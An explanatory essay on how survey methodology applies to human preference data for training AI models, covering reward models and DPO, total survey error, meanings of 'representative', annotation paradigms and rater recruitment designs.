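# Survey and Public Opinion Methods for Modelling Human Preferences in AI

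## How preference models are trained and how surveys are judged

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Training on a large amount of writing makes it fluent and gives it considerable knowledge, but predicting the next words of a web page is a different task from answering someone's question well. Companies that build chatbots therefore add a stage of training based on human judgement, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two or more answers to the same request and choose the best one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers highly.

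The people whose choices train a preference model are rarely picked at random, and they are few compared with the people who use the resulting AI system. Survey methodology, the discipline behind opinion polls and official household surveys, has dealt with a similar problem for most of a century. Survey researchers try to learn about a whole population from the answers of a small part of it, and those answers depend on how the questions are asked. A growing body of research now applies their methods to the data that AI developers collect.

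### From a comparison to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) documents in unusual detail how OpenAI built InstructGPT in 2022 from its earlier model GPT-3. Although InstructGPT is now old, its three training stages remain the standard pattern. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (the requests that users type), and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so that four answers gave 6 comparisons and nine gave 36, and fitted a preference model (more commonly called a reward model) to the pairs. Third, OpenAI tuned the language model to produce answers that the preference model scored highly.

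A single comparison shows which answer a rater preferred, but not why. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a review of the method for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many chatbots. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and cautioned that political positions change. The rater preferred the second answer, perhaps because it was right or perhaps because it was careful.

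The preference model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the preference model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a high score is not evidence that an answer is good in itself.

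Training adjusts the model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training on many thousands of comparisons reduces the total penalty, and the fitted model can then score responses that no rater saw.

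A preference model is reliable only on text similar to what raters compared. If a language model is tuned without limit to raise its preference-model scores, it can end up producing text that scores highly for the wrong reasons. Developers therefore maximise the average score minus a penalty during tuning. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the model before tuning.

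Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO uses the fact that the best possible tuned model under this objective determines the score of every response, up to a constant for each prompt. Apart from that constant, the score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the original. Substituting this expression for r in the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant and leaves a penalty that developers can minimise directly on the language model, without a separate preference model or reinforcement learning.

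Both routes use the same comparisons and make the same assumption about them. The formula has a score for each response but no term for the person who judged it, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, it treats all raters as if they shared one underlying set of preferences. When raters' preferences differ, the fitted scores blend them in proportions that depend on who did the rating. OpenAI's researchers wrote that their procedure fitted InstructGPT to the stated preferences of their contractors and themselves, and they did not claim that it captured any broader notion of human values.

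### How survey researchers judge data

Survey researchers would start by asking which people the data are supposed to describe. Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, in its section *Representation*, explains the terms using the failed forecast of the 1936 presidential election by the American magazine *Literary Digest*. The target population is the group researchers want to learn about, in this case voters. The sampling frame is the list of people they can reach, which here held 10 million names, mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. The sample is the part of the frame they try to contact, and the magazine tried everyone. The respondents are those who answer, here 2.4 million people. Their ballots pointed to a clear victory for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. Telephone and car owners were wealthier than other voters and leaned towards Landon,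 and Landon's supporters were also more likely to return their ballots.

The poll had roughly a thousand times as many respondents as a modern political poll. That gave it very little variance, the random scatter one would see on repeating the exercise, and did nothing about its bias, the error that would recur every time. *Errors of nonobservation*, a textbook chapter on studies that use smartphones and fitness trackers, gives the arithmetic. The expected squared error of an estimate equals its bias squared plus its variance. For an average, the bias that comes from an incomplete frame is

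bias = (U / N) × (average among people the frame covers − average among people it misses)

where U / N is the share of the target population that the frame misses. Suppose that a list of online workers misses 80% of a chatbot's users, that 60% of the users on the list prefer answer A, and that 40% of the rest do. The bias is 0.8 × 20, or 16 percentage points: a flawless survey of everyone on the list would report 60% for A when the true figure is 44%. If the two groups felt the same about A and B, missing the 80% would cost nothing. Error in this sense belongs to a particular estimate and never to a whole dataset. One rater pool may serve perfectly well for deciding which of two recipes is clearer, and badly for deciding which of two answers about abortion is fairer.

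Coverage is one of the sources of error that survey researchers group under the term total survey error. Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, describe this framework as the central organising structure of their field. It separates problems of representation, which concern who answers, from problems of measurement, which concern what the answers reveal about what the researcher wants to know. *Bit by Bit*, in *The total survey error framework*, explains that perfect sampling with bad questions produces bad estimates, as does bad sampling with perfect questions.

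*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapted the inventory to social media posts and clicks, where nobody asks a question, so extending it to preference data is a smaller step than it may seem. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers, matches several of the inventory's entries to labelling, the broader term for any task in which people attach judgements to data. The remaining entries can be matched by the same reasoning.

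| Error | In a survey | In a preference dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The frame misses part of the target population or includes outsiders | The platforms that supply raters miss many of the people who will use the model |
| Sampling | The sample differs from the frame, by chance or because the procedure favours some people | Chance and screening tests decide which workers get the job |
| Nonresponse | People refuse to take part or skip questions | Workers decline or drop out, and raters skip prompts |
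| Adjustment | Reweighting after the survey corrects the sample badly | Weights rest on the wrong characteristics of raters |
| Validity | The question misses the concept that the researcher has in mind | "Which is better?" captures something other than the quality the developer wants |
| Response error | People understand the question but cannot or will not answer it accurately | Raters tire, guess or take shortcuts |
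| Processing | Coding and cleaning alter the answers | Splitting rankings, taking majority votes or discarding disputed items alters the choices |

InstructGPT is an example of nearly every row of the table. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the work platform Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, and chose them partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%. This is ordinary quality control when a task has a right answer, but on matters of taste or values it favours people who already share the researchers' opinions. Choosing poll respondents this way would cause serious sampling bias.

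Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their result depended on the particular contractors they used. They split the contractors into five groups and trained preference models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. New raters, who had not been screened, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. This is decent evidence that the result was not due to which contractors happened to be chosen. It is not evidence about coverage, because the new raters came from the same two suppliers, so both groups excluded anyone those suppliers could not reach.

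OpenAI's contractors had not written most of the prompts they judged, so they had to guess what the writer wanted, and OpenAI told them to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear. Their instructions also changed from putting helpfulness to the user first during training to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so "better" meant different things at the two stages. Two contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but this figure doesn't show how much of the remaining disagreement came from carelessness and how much from real differences of opinion.

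When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the preference model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training data. OpenAI fixed this by handling all the pairs from one prompt as a unit. A survey statistician might have expected the problem, since 36 comparisons from one person's ranking carry much less information than 36 answers from 36 people.

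The comparisons could not be weighted to adjust for who made them. Only 19 contractors answered a voluntary survey about their background, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody could have linked its answers to particular comparisons.

A preference dataset also contains a second sample, its prompts, which the survey inventory of errors doesn't properly cover. Survey researchers write their questions, whereas developers mostly collect their prompts, so the short course by Eckman and colleagues adds the choice of items to its list of possible errors. InstructGPT's prompts were over 96% English and came largely from customers who used a trial page on OpenAI's website, with a limit of 200 per user. None came from customers who had built the model into their own products.

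No one could measure the combined size of all these errors, and this is seldom done even for surveys. Groves and Lyberg note that most surveys never use the costly designs needed to measure each component of error. They see the framework's lasting value in planning, where it helps researchers balance errors against costs. It is likely to help AI developers in the same way.

### Labelling as a web survey

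Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, make the fullest case for treating labelling as a kind of survey. A rater sees some material and a fixed set of answers to click, much as a web survey respondent does. The question may be one of fact (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or of opinion (which response is most helpful?). They argue that labelling and surveys both also need answers that reflect what people really think, from people who represent the relevant population.

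The visual similarity between labelling tasks and survey questions proves little by itself, so the argument rests mainly on the predictions that follow from it. If raters go through the same mental steps as survey respondents, they should take the same shortcuts, and survey research has decades of findings on when people take them. Eckman and colleagues report one such prediction that held. In an experiment by Kern and colleagues (2023), splitting a crowded labelling screen into two raised the rate at which people marked tweets as hateful or offensive, as expected from survey research on question formats, and models trained on those labels performed better. A second prediction is that labels will be biased whenever the traits that draw people to labelling work also influence their judgements. For the same reason, a survey about health insurance that recruits in doctors' waiting rooms will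 find too many insured people, because having insurance makes people more likely to be there. Most of the evidence comes from tasks like labelling tweets, which differ from comparing two chatbot answers, so the case is highly plausible but has less direct evidence behind it.

The same authors acknowledge that rating differs from answering a survey. A survey respondent answers a set number of different questions, while a rater judges one similar item after another and often chooses when to stop. Boredom and practice can therefore affect ratings more than survey answers. The most persistent raters can also supply a large share of the data, whereas each poll respondent normally fills in one questionnaire.

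Surveys also usually ask people about themselves, while raters judge an object. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) expresses this difference in the notation of measurement theory. If someone who watches three hours of television a day reports two hours on one occasion and four on another, each report is the person's true value plus an error. In labelling, the true value conventionally belongs to the item, so if two raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The paper then extends the model to tasks where each rater may have their own true value.

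Preference data include both questions with a correct answer and questions of opinion. Who governs South Africa has the same answer for everybody, but whether the added caution improves the reply depends on the reader, so a rater judging that is in effect a survey respondent. Eckman and colleagues make the same exception to the contrast they draw, because human feedback often aims to capture personal opinions. InstructGPT's contractors had to imagine what another person wanted, so they resemble what survey researchers call proxy respondents, who answer on someone else's behalf.

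The remaining difference is their purpose. A health insurance survey is used to estimate the share of adults who lack cover. Preference labels are used to find patterns that predict judgements on unlabelled cases, not to estimate the share of people who favour one existing answer over another. Eckman and colleagues conclude that the labels on any single item need not reflect the population, as long as the dataset as a whole does.

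For preference models, the gap is narrower than this suggests. When raters differ, the 0.73 in the earlier example works as an estimate of how many of the people who supplied the comparisons would choose A, even if no one has rated that pair. But large labelling projects typically collect only about three judgements per item, too few to check the estimate for a single item. For specialist work, the check may be pointless anyway. In their short course, Eckman and colleagues rank expertise above representativeness for niche tasks.

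In 2024 the same authors were still surprised by how little AI research had drawn on survey methodology, though they allowed that practitioners might know more of it than they published. They attributed part of the gap to habit, since survey researchers like to measure a bias and trace its cause, while AI researchers look for a remedy they can distribute as software. The two fields have exchanged more ideas since then. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends that developers sample from the population of people who will use a system. Liu and colleagues describe the training pipeline in statistical terms and propose a research agenda for statisticians. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues presented *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, which draws on sixty years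 of behavioural research to examine whether raters' choices express preferences at all.

Survey researchers are also starting to learn where machine learning could use their methods. Eckman and colleagues taught their short course on 12 May 2026 at the conference of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body. One of the three teachers works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies and labelling. The course covered survey practices that machine learning still lacks, including trial runs of the labelling task and proper records of how developers select raters. One discussion question was whether the survey industry should start collecting training data itself.

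## Words that mean different things in survey research and machine learning

AI developers and survey researchers use many of the same words, sometimes with different meanings, so they can misunderstand each other without noticing. A survey statistician who reads that a team sampled 1,000 responses and calibrated its model may picture a poll adjusted to match the census. But the team probably had a model generate 1,000 answers and then checked whether its predicted probabilities were accurate.

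| Term | Usual meaning in survey research | Usual meaning in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | Supports accurate conclusions about a named population | Varied enough to learn from, or similar to the data the model will meet in use |
| Bias | The part of an estimate's error that would recur in repeated surveys | Systematic error in predictions, unequal treatment of groups, or a constant inside a neural network |
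| Sampling | Selecting people from a frame | Selecting training examples, or drawing a model's output at random from its predicted probabilities |
| Weight | How many people a respondent stands for | A number inside the model that training adjusts, or the influence of one training example |
| Calibration | Adjusting weights to match known population totals | Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies |
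| Noise | Random variation between samples, or between one person's answers on different occasions | Often, any label that departs from the accepted one |
| Ground truth | Usually called the true value: what a perfectly accurate answer from this respondent would be | The label that developers treat as correct for an item |
| Validity | Whether a question measures the intended concept | Often judged by accuracy on data held back from training |
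| Preference | How a person ranks some options, as distinct from an opinion, attitude or value | A recorded choice between two responses |

Confusing sampling people with sampling a model's answers makes results look more certain than they are. Generating 1,000 answers instead of 10 reduces random error from the model, but if 40 raters judge all the answers, the results still reflect only 40 people's opinions. A margin of error calculated as if 1,000 people had responded would be far too narrow.

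The likelier mistake with weights is to use them in training but not in evaluation. A developer might give some raters' comparisons more influence during training, then report the model's unweighted accuracy on the remaining comparisons. That figure still measures how well the model suits the rater pool. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026), a guideline for health researchers who train models on survey data, calls for survey weights in both training and evaluation when the aim is prediction. In its tests, the choice of evaluation metric made a larger and more consistent difference than the choice of training method.

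The word "calibration" can cause similar confusion. In the earlier example, 60% of the online workers on the list prefer answer A, compared with 44% of all users. A preference model that predicts 60% is perfectly calibrated in the machine-learning sense when tested on those workers, but it is wrong for the users. In survey calibration, researchers try to close that gap by giving more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented on the list. This fails if the few such people on the list have the same preferences as the other workers.

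"Preference" can mislead because it suggests more than a choice between two responses. Social scientists commonly use "opinion" for what someone says about a particular issue, "attitude" for a lasting tendency to favour or oppose something, and "value" for a broad principle, such as fairness, that shapes many attitudes. A rater who picks the shorter of two answers about assisted dying has revealed a preference between two texts. The choice is weak evidence of the rater's attitude to assisted dying and even weaker evidence of how much the rater values personal freedom. A developer who describes a model trained on such choices as aligned with human values has left out several steps in the inference from choices to values. Some choices may not express a settled preference, although Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many do, particularly when one response is clearly better.

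### What "representative" can mean

"Representative" is the most contested word in the table. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces its history through both statistics and politics. In 1895 the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a carefully designed sample could serve as an "approximate miniature" of a country. Some members thought the idea was dangerous, because official statisticians at the time were supposed to count everybody.

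Kiaer had tried two ways of choosing people. One used arbitrary rules, such as the first letter of a surname, so that nobody's preferences could influence the selection. The other used census figures to decide how many people to take from each county, and trusted fieldworkers to visit a suitable mixture of households. An arbitrary rule guards against favouritism but can still, by chance, produce a sample unlike the population. Matching to the census ensures that the sample resembles the population on the characteristics checked, but it may not resemble it on others.

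The Institute endorsed both approaches in 1926. A 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman helped establish random selection as the standard. It also changed what "representative" described, applying the word to the method of sampling and estimation instead of the sample. If researchers know everyone's chance of selection, they can deliberately recruit more people from a small group than its share of the population and correct for this with weights. The resulting sample doesn't look like the population, but it supports accurate estimates.

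No sample can resemble the population in every respect. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with a Jorge Luis Borges story about a group that tries to assemble a congress of the whole world. One member might represent cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards, and the list of categories is endless. Someone has to decide which characteristics matter, and that decision can exclude people. Many readers saw *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, as a portrait of typical America. Helen and Robert Lynd had chosen the town partly for its mostly white, native-born population, and they left Black residents out of their results.

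In politics, representing people can mean resembling them, having their authority to act, or knowing their interests well. American crop statistics moved from the last of these meanings to the first. From the 1860s, volunteers reported on harvests in their neighbourhoods, and the Department of Agriculture valued them because they were better judges than ordinary farmers. Their reports proved inaccurate, partly because neighbours misled them, so in the 1920s officials began asking farmers only about their own farms. It then mattered whether the farmers who reported resembled the rest. Random sampling eventually dealt with that problem, but it ended the department's long relationships with its volunteers.

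A rater pool can be representative in three senses. It can resemble the public, with every group present in proportion. It can cover the public's variety, with enough people from each group for a model to learn what they prefer, which often means recruiting more people from small groups than their share of the population. Or the public can authorise it to decide on their behalf. A pool that is representative in one sense may not be representative in the others.

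Chasalow and Levy point out that machine-learning researchers use "representation bias" both for a sample that is out of proportion to the population and for poor performance on a small group in a proportional sample. For example, a proportional pool of 1,000 raters would contain only 20 people from a group that makes up 2% of the population. That pool is suitable for estimating the overall average, but a preference model trained on it may predict the small group's choices badly. Recruiting 200 people from the group to fix this makes the sample disproportionate, unless weights restore the proportions.

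A claim that raters resemble a population needs details, such as which characteristics were matched and how closely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries whose creators wanted raters to mirror users of generative AI. They had no figures on users' ethnicity, so they matched it to the census or the best alternative. Their balanced subsets come within a 10% margin on age, gender and ethnicity. This matching is unusually careful, but it doesn't show that the raters share other users' opinions.

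*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) argues that models should also reproduce how people's answers to different questions are related. If half a country supports one policy and half supports another, the supporters could be the same people or entirely different people, and matching each question separately would miss this. The paper compared two ways of making language models answer the World Values Survey as members of demographic groups. A model trained on text from those groups showed promising results on single questions. Neither it nor a model told to play a persona faithfully reproduced the links between answers, and the trained model did worse.

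Even a close demographic match with the public doesn't give survey respondents or AI raters authority over how their answers are used. George Gallup promoted early opinion polls as restoring the "voice of the common man", but they also served businesses, newspapers and political parties, and respondents had no power over how anyone used the results. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that raters could hold some authority over an AI system if they were a random or representative group and the developer agreed to be bound by their judgements. InstructGPT's contractors instead had a role Coyne calls extension, applying OpenAI's own preferences to more cases than its researchers had time to judge. Raters in that role don't need to resemble the public. Raters can also provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Coyne warns that a company could advertise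 its raters as the public's voice while keeping control, and so appear to hand over responsibility for harm that remains its own.

### Estimating a share and predicting a choice

Several of these misunderstandings arise because survey research estimates a population's views, while machine learning predicts new judgements. In 1942 the statistician W. Edwards Deming described a machine that makes bolts, which its owner packs in boxes. The owner may want to know how many bolts in a box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine produces on average. Inspecting every bolt in the box answers the first question completely. The second also concerns bolts that don't exist yet, so even a perfect count of every box leaves some uncertainty. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts, Salgado and Daas, 2024) uses this example to explain that official statistics mostly describe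 the box, while machine learning is used to learn about the machine.

In these terms, a preference model concerns the machine, because it has to predict choices between answers that do not exist yet. Even a full census of users' opinions on today's answers would not be enough to train a perfect model.

Estimating a share and predicting individual choices can require different methods. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the cautious answer in each of 100 pairs, and that a developer knows nothing else about them. The best guess for any person is "cautious", which is right 60% of the time, but adding up those guesses gives an estimate that 100% of people prefer caution. Guessing "cautious" at random 60% of the time would give the right share, but only 52% of the individual guesses would be correct (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that reports a probability of 0.6 instead of a single choice avoids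 this conflict, as long as 0.6 is right for the population and not only for the raters.

Developers usually test a model on data held back from the dataset used to train it, so the training and test data come from the same source. Puts and colleagues explain that such a test can establish internal validity, meaning that the model has learned the relationships in its data, but not external validity, meaning that it works elsewhere. High accuracy on the test also doesn't by itself establish validity in the survey sense, meaning that the model measures what it is meant to measure. If raters tend to favour long answers, a model can predict their choices very well while measuring length instead of helpfulness.

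Government statistical offices now use machine-learning predictions in their estimates. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) explains that offices often train a flexible model on the same data they use for the estimate. Using the same data for both can affect the estimate's bias and make its confidence intervals unreliable, even when the predictions are good.

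Separate vocabularies have also led the fields to solve the same problem twice. Suppose a researcher has machine predictions for a large set of items and human labels for a small random part of it. A sensible estimate of the average is

average prediction for all items + average of (human label − prediction) for the labelled items

Machine-learning researchers use the term "prediction-powered inference" (PPI) for correcting an estimate based on a model's predictions with a smaller set of human labels. Suppose a model predicts that the longer answer wins in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People judge 500 of those pairs, chosen at random, and the longer answer wins in 64% of them, but the model predicted 72%. The model was 8 points too high on the judged pairs, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 62%. PPI quickly became popular. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) shows that it belongs to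 a family of methods that survey statisticians already had, and sets out when the two coincide. Users who know this can draw on what survey statisticians have learned about the method's assumptions, including how much depends on how researchers choose the items for people to label.

### One correct label or several

Survey researchers and machine learning developers can disagree about what raters are for, and the terms "ground truth" and "noise" obscure this. Puts and colleagues argue that a training set is by definition not the ground truth, because its labels are measurements and contain errors. A pollster would object more strongly when the labels record opinions. If 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A, the pollster reports 60%, but a developer who treats the majority choice as the truth and the other 40 judgements as noise discards the division of opinion that the pollster set out to measure.

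There is still a good case for a single correct label. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this approach prescriptive. Raters apply one belief set out in the guidelines, whatever they think themselves. A social media company, for example, needs its moderation system to enforce its policy consistently. Disagreement then means that either a rater has made a mistake or the guidelines need work. Written guidelines also let outsiders see which belief the company has chosen and challenge that choice.

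Röttger and colleagues compared this with a descriptive approach, which invites personal opinions. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. Their agreement appears below, along with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

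| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Simply asking people to apply "the criteria" had no visible effect, so the detailed guidelines seem to have produced the agreement. This is strong evidence that a developer can get raters to apply one standard. But raters could agree just as closely while applying a terrible policy, so their agreement is no evidence that the standard is good.

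The case for keeping several labels is strongest when people legitimately differ. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. *Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself, and the paper argues that developers should preserve differences in people's values even where doing so does not improve a model's performance. This position still allows for single decisions, just as a court has to issue one ruling but can record the dissenting judges' reasons.

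The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general, and they mainly object to datasets whose creators never chose between the two. Coyne finds this problem in InstructGPT's instructions, which asked contractors to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A contractor could reasonably have applied company policy, personal judgement or community standards, and a dataset that mixes all three is hard to interpret.

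Chew and colleagues offer a way to test whether a task is better described by a single shared truth or by a separate truth for each person. In their dataset, four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs of sentences, and explained their answers. Two months later, under blind conditions, the same people assessed everyone's answers and explanations, including their own. When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the consensus as errors, a good deal of the variation in errors came from the sentence pairs. When they counted only answers that people later rejected as their own mistakes, almost none came from the sentence pairs, and stable differences between the four people mattered most. They conclude that individual truths describe this task better, which is surprising because the task looks like an exercise in logic. The result is suggestive at best because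 there were only four raters, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that raters can agree consistently because they share a bad shortcut.

### A proposed common vocabulary

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) proposes that both fields borrow their terms from measurement theory, the social-science study of how to turn concepts into data. Under this proposal, a team would define its concept, design a way to measure it, apply the measure and then check it for reliability (whether it would give the same result again) and validity (whether the result is right). The proposal draws on a review of 132 publications on annotation quality and interviews with ten researchers in North America, all of whom had labelled data themselves.

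The interviews suggest that better terms alone won't change habits. Most of the researchers measured agreement among their raters, and several knew that people can agree on a wrong answer. They aimed for high agreement anyway, because reviewers expected it. Few had asked the same rater to judge an item again later, and one said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Another said that political scientists had long used pairwise comparisons without other fields knowing about it.

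Harvey and colleagues trace annotation problems to five sources. The examples below apply their definitions to comparisons of chatbot answers.

| Source | What it means | Example | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater did not follow the instructions | A tired rater clicks the wrong answer | Retrain raters, give feedback or remove some raters |
| Ambiguity | The instructions contain too little information | "Better" could mean safer or more useful | Improve the instructions or the answer categories |
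| Impossibility | The item contains too little information | The prompt refers to a missing document | Repair or remove the item |
| Subjectivity | The judgement depends on personal values or beliefs | Raters differ on how much caution they like | Improve the instructions or the answer categories |
| Identity | The rater is not from the desired population | A chatbot does the rating in place of a person | Remove such raters |

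These distinctions would settle some disputes about low agreement between raters. Managers often assume that the raters were careless, and some reject the work and refuse to pay for it. If the instructions were ambiguous, replacing the raters won't help. Asking raters to judge some items twice can provide a clue, since a rater with a firm opinion should repeat it, while one who guessed may not. This test isn't conclusive, because someone who misunderstood the instructions may misunderstand them the same way again.

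The scheme's treatment of subjectivity fits preference data less well, because it uses the same remedies as for ambiguity. Those remedies make sense if the team wants one standard. But when the aim is to learn what people prefer, the differences between them are the result, and instructions that remove those differences would spoil the data. Harvey and colleagues themselves note that agreement may mean little for judgements of preference. It is more useful here to follow Coyne's advice and divide the task into parts, treating each according to its purpose. Experts could check whether an answer gives the right date, which has one correct label, while a sample of users could judge whether its tone is pleasant, and the data would keep the full spread of their opinions.

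The five sources also describe only the labels that a team has collected. Removing raters from outside the desired population does not add the people from that population who never joined, so the scheme cannot replace the survey researcher's account of coverage and nonresponse. The scheme assumes that the team already knows which population it wants.

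## Choosing the population and recruiting the raters

Before recruiting anyone, a developer has to decide whose preferences the model should reflect. The target population could be the system's current users, all adults in a country, everyone the system affects, or the whole world. Current users are a sensible choice for questions of style, because they read the answers. But they don't include people who tried the system and gave up on it, or people it affects indirectly. If an employer uses a language model to sort job applications, the applicants have a stake in its judgements even if they have never used a language model themselves. For political topics, a country's adults may be a better choice. The world's population includes everyone, but there is no complete list of people to sample from.

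The choice of population can change the results more than the statistical technique does. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and weighted their answers to two different populations. No census counts AI users, so Zou estimated who they are by multiplying the number of adults in each age and education group, from census data, by the share of that group who use AI, from Pew Research Center figures. For example, if two age groups are the same size, and 60% of the younger group and 20% of the older group use AI, then 75% of users are in the younger group.

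| Result | Weighted to AI users | Weighted to all adults |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is the main assistant | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Gemini is the main assistant | 25.4% | 30.5% |
| Claude is the main assistant | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| Effective sample size | About 1,800 | About 620 |

Both columns come from the same questionnaires. Zou considers the second column a mistake, because the survey included only people who use AI. Weighting it to all adults uses the answers of users who are rare in the sample, such as older people, in place of answers from people who don't use AI. A developer who wants the preferences of all adults therefore has to recruit non-users, since weighting can't supply their answers. Adding industry to the weights for AI users moved four key results by 0.7 percentage points on average, while switching to all adults moved them by 3.6.

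### Who writes the prompts

The prompts in a preference dataset also have a target population, usually the requests that the system will receive, which can differ considerably from the population of users. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users but had a 33% share for coding tasks. Heavy users also make up a larger share of requests than of users. A developer whose raters match its users could therefore still have them judge the wrong mixture of prompts.

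Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let the raters write the prompts. They asked each participant to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something related to the participant's values, and two about something controversial. These instructions strongly affected what people discussed. Controversial conversations were often about abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict, while the open ones tended towards recipes, travel and popular culture. Participants' backgrounds had a weaker effect. About 11% of the links tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

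The mixture of prompts also affected which model ranked highest. Zephyr-7b, an open-weight model, ranked highly in controversial conversations but not in open ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower than they did on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. Kirk and colleagues suggest that different prompts, people or incentives could explain the gap.

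Letting raters choose their own prompts is realistic, but it makes groups harder to compare. If older raters give a model lower scores, they may have different tastes or may simply have asked it harder questions. PRISM allows some comparisons because participants sometimes asked the same thing independently. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Individuals still disagreed when the prompt and answers were the same, so the choice of topic doesn't explain all the disagreement.

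### Probability panels, quota samples and convenience pools

A probability panel is a group of people whom a survey organisation has selected at random and recruited to take surveys regularly. Rice, du Toit and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to Common Data Visualization Types Among the U.S. Adult Population*, used the AmeriSpeak panel to find out which kinds of chart Americans had seen. The research organisation NORC runs the panel, which has more than 54,000 members and is drawn from a sampling frame covering over 97% of US households. For each survey, NORC selects members at random within 48 strata defined by age, education, gender, race and Hispanic ethnicity, and weights the answers to match census figures. The chart survey had to exclude members who answer only by telephone because they couldn't see the charts. Comparing two long chatbot answers by telephone would also be difficult.

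A quota sample fills a set number of places for each group, such as women or people over 65, usually with volunteers on an online platform. But a 70-year-old who has joined an online work platform may differ from most 70-year-olds in ways that affect how they judge a chatbot.

A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to hire. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) describes most rater pools as convenience samples and proposes choosing raters by a lottery like those used for citizens' assemblies. InstructGPT's 40 contractors are an example of a convenience sample. In an early Anthropic dataset, 28 workers, all in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback.

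| Design | Coverage | Cost | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability panel | Nearly all households in one country | High, because the operator must find and keep people who did not volunteer | Many of those selected decline |
| Quota sample from an online platform | People who have joined the platform | Moderate: PRISM budgeted about £10 per participant | Volunteers differ from other people in the same quota |
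| Convenience pool | People the developer or its supplier can easily hire | Usually low to set up | Selection may be related to people's judgements in unknown ways |

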